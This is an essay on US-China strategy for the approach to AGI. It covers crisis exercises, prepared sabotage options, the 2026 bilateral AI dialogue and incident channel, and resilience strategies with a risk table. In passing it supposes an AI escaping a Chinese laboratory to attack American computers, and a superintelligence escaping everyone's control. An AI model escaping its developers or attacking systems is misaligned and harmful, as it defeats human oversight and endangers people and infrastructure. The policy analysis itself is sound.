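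The exercise would need to include ambiguity. CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these could blur together if AGI does not arrive at a clear and visible moment. A game that told players which phase they were in would leave out the hardest part of the decision. In RAND's exercises, Smith and colleagues found that how seriously players considered options that could destabilise relations with China depended partly on whether they thought being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players also wanted the government to be able to judge that advantage quickly.

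### Do prepared options make haste more likely?

An exercise on whether to intervene would probably produce plans for intervening, which could save time. If preparation cut the time needed to carry out sabotage from two weeks to a day, the time saved would cover almost all of the two-week vote. A state without prepared options might have to commit itself by starting the operation long before it was sure.

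But prepared options can tempt leaders to act. A president can order an attack in one meeting if staff have already written the plan. Secret access to a rival's network can disappear when the rival updates its software, so officials may argue for using it before they lose it. If the rival discovers the preparations, it may assume an attack is coming and speed up its own work.

Past cases give some support to both views. Planning may encourage restraint when it shows that an attack would be difficult. The 1963 plan for attacking China's nuclear sites, for example, showed how hard a conventional attack would be. But planning may encourage haste when it makes an attack easy. In June 2025, American forces were ready, and they struck Iran within three days of the White House saying that the president would decide within two weeks.

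A government could reduce the danger by planning how to deliberate as well as how to attack. Smith and colleagues report that players in another RAND exercise wanted a way to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly, stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. Only some of that preparation concerns attack. A plan that contained only targets would let the government attack sooner without helping it deliberate faster. If the plan also listed the questions to put to the rival, the analysts who would review the evidence and the legislators who would vote, the government could deliberate as quickly as it could attack.

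The opponents of prepared options are therefore right about plans that consist only of strikes. Their argument is weaker against preparation in general, because an unprepared government can also act hastily, especially if it believes it must start early.

### Talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and CNAS notes that they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI after another meeting in Washington in September. They also agreed to create a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

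The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", makes them sound more specific than they are. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole. China officially calls the talks an "AI Dialogue". Neither government has announced a red line for recursive self-improvement or a right to inspect data centres.

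Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the aims in a speech on 10 November. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), from ChinaTechNews. Shared methods could help with verification later, because inspectors and their hosts would already agree on what a test result meant. According to the same report, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

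The incident channel could prevent one kind of false alarm. If an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American computers, China could explain within hours that it had not ordered the attack. Either government could also use the channel to ask about a suspicious data centre without spending days finding the right officials. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

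A state that had secretly begun a recursion could also use the channel to deny it. The other side could not check the denial without inspections or good spies. The channel is therefore much better suited to accidents that both governments want to contain than to a deliberate bid for dominance.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both countries keep to this, neither should let an AI alone order an attack on the other's data centres. But a human could approve the AI's recommendation in a minute, so the agreement doesn't guarantee time to deliberate.

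The most useful next step for deliberation would be for the two governments to agree how long a state has to answer a question sent through the channel, and what kind of answer would count. Even a 72-hour deadline would let an innocent country know how long it had to explain itself. Such a rule would be easier to agree on than inspections, but it would settle few cases without inspections.

### Making it less costly to be late

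The other methods give a state more time before its chance to sabotage the rival disappears. A state could also try to make that loss matter less. Mazarr calls his version of this approach "Resilient Equilibrium", and it has four parts:

1. **Restraint.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
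2. **Intelligence.** The United States would learn as much as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and watch for signs of misuse or loss of control.
3. **Keeping up.** The United States would continue to invest in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
4. **Resilience.** It would protect its AI industry against attack, improve cybersecurity, strengthen its infrastructure and prepare the population for disruption.

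Resilience is the most important part. Mazarr wants the United States to keep the means to retaliate whatever happens, as it and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War, so that no attacker could expect an attack made possible by superintelligence to go unpunished. He admits that promises of restraint would not be enough on their own, because the two governments don't trust each other enough.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, written for RAND by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes something similar. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-improving, AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster however the technology develops, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

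In the earlier calculation, resilience reduces L, the state's loss if a real threat isn't stopped. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of losing the window, assuming that the check is perfect and that sabotage is fully effective but causes the state a loss of 20.

| Probability that the threat is real | Resilient state (L = 40) | Original example (L = 100) | Threat to the state's survival (L = 1,000) |
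|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No limit | 58% | 5% |
| 50% | No limit | 25% | 2% |
| 70% | 43% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 11% | 3% | 0.2% |

A state that is 70% sure of the threat can accept four times as much risk if resilience reduces its loss from 100 to 40. Resilience helps even in a takeoff of a few weeks, when a state might have no time for an inspection however well it had prepared. Faster votes or earlier detection would help less in that case.

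The last column contains the main objection. If superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, preparation may not protect anyone. Better cybersecurity and spare power stations would not save a state whose enemy could disable its nuclear weapons. Once it was fairly sure of the threat, such a state would have to act almost immediately, and its leaders would reconsider a promise not to attack before anything else.

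Mazarr thinks this is unlikely to happen because he expects progress to be gradual. He argues that biology and strategy are too complicated for a more intelligent AI to master all at once, and that a new weapon still has to be manufactured. He acknowledges that leaders could think differently if a single, profound threshold forced them to confront the possibility of defeat, but says the strategy has "shock absorbers" even for moments that feel like a brink.

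Others share part of his doubt. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make a country geopolitically dominant, because the country would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might sometimes fail. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, a state that missed its chance to stop a rival's superintelligence might have months or years before the rival could use it decisively. The state could spend that time catching up, negotiating or protecting its nuclear forces.

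How reassuring this is also depends on the speed of the takeoff. AI might take years to go from helping with research to being able to disable an arsenal in Mazarr's scenario, but only weeks in a fast takeoff. His strategy therefore works best when a state already has the most time to deliberate. In a fast takeoff, it would be more valuable but less likely to succeed. Protection for the nuclear deterrent is the exception, because a government can build it years ahead and it might hold even against a much more capable enemy.

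Some kinds of resilience would also leave the rival less time to deliberate. Mazarr proposes hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry and hardening them against attack. China would then find it harder to tell whether a recursion had begun, and its chance to stop one could end much sooner. It might decide to act before these protections were in place. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. Brookings adds that such protection is expensive and may not be reliable.

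Strengthening hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems seems safer for both sides, because it reduces a country's potential losses and doesn't hide its AI research. A suspicious rival might still see it as preparation for war. It would also do little against a superintelligence that had escaped everyone's control, because every country would then be in the same danger, no matter when it noticed.

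Resilience is also easier for a rich country than for a poor one. The United States and China can each hope to match the other's progress by investing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. So even if two well-prepared superpowers gave each other time to deliberate, a third nuclear power might still think it had no time.
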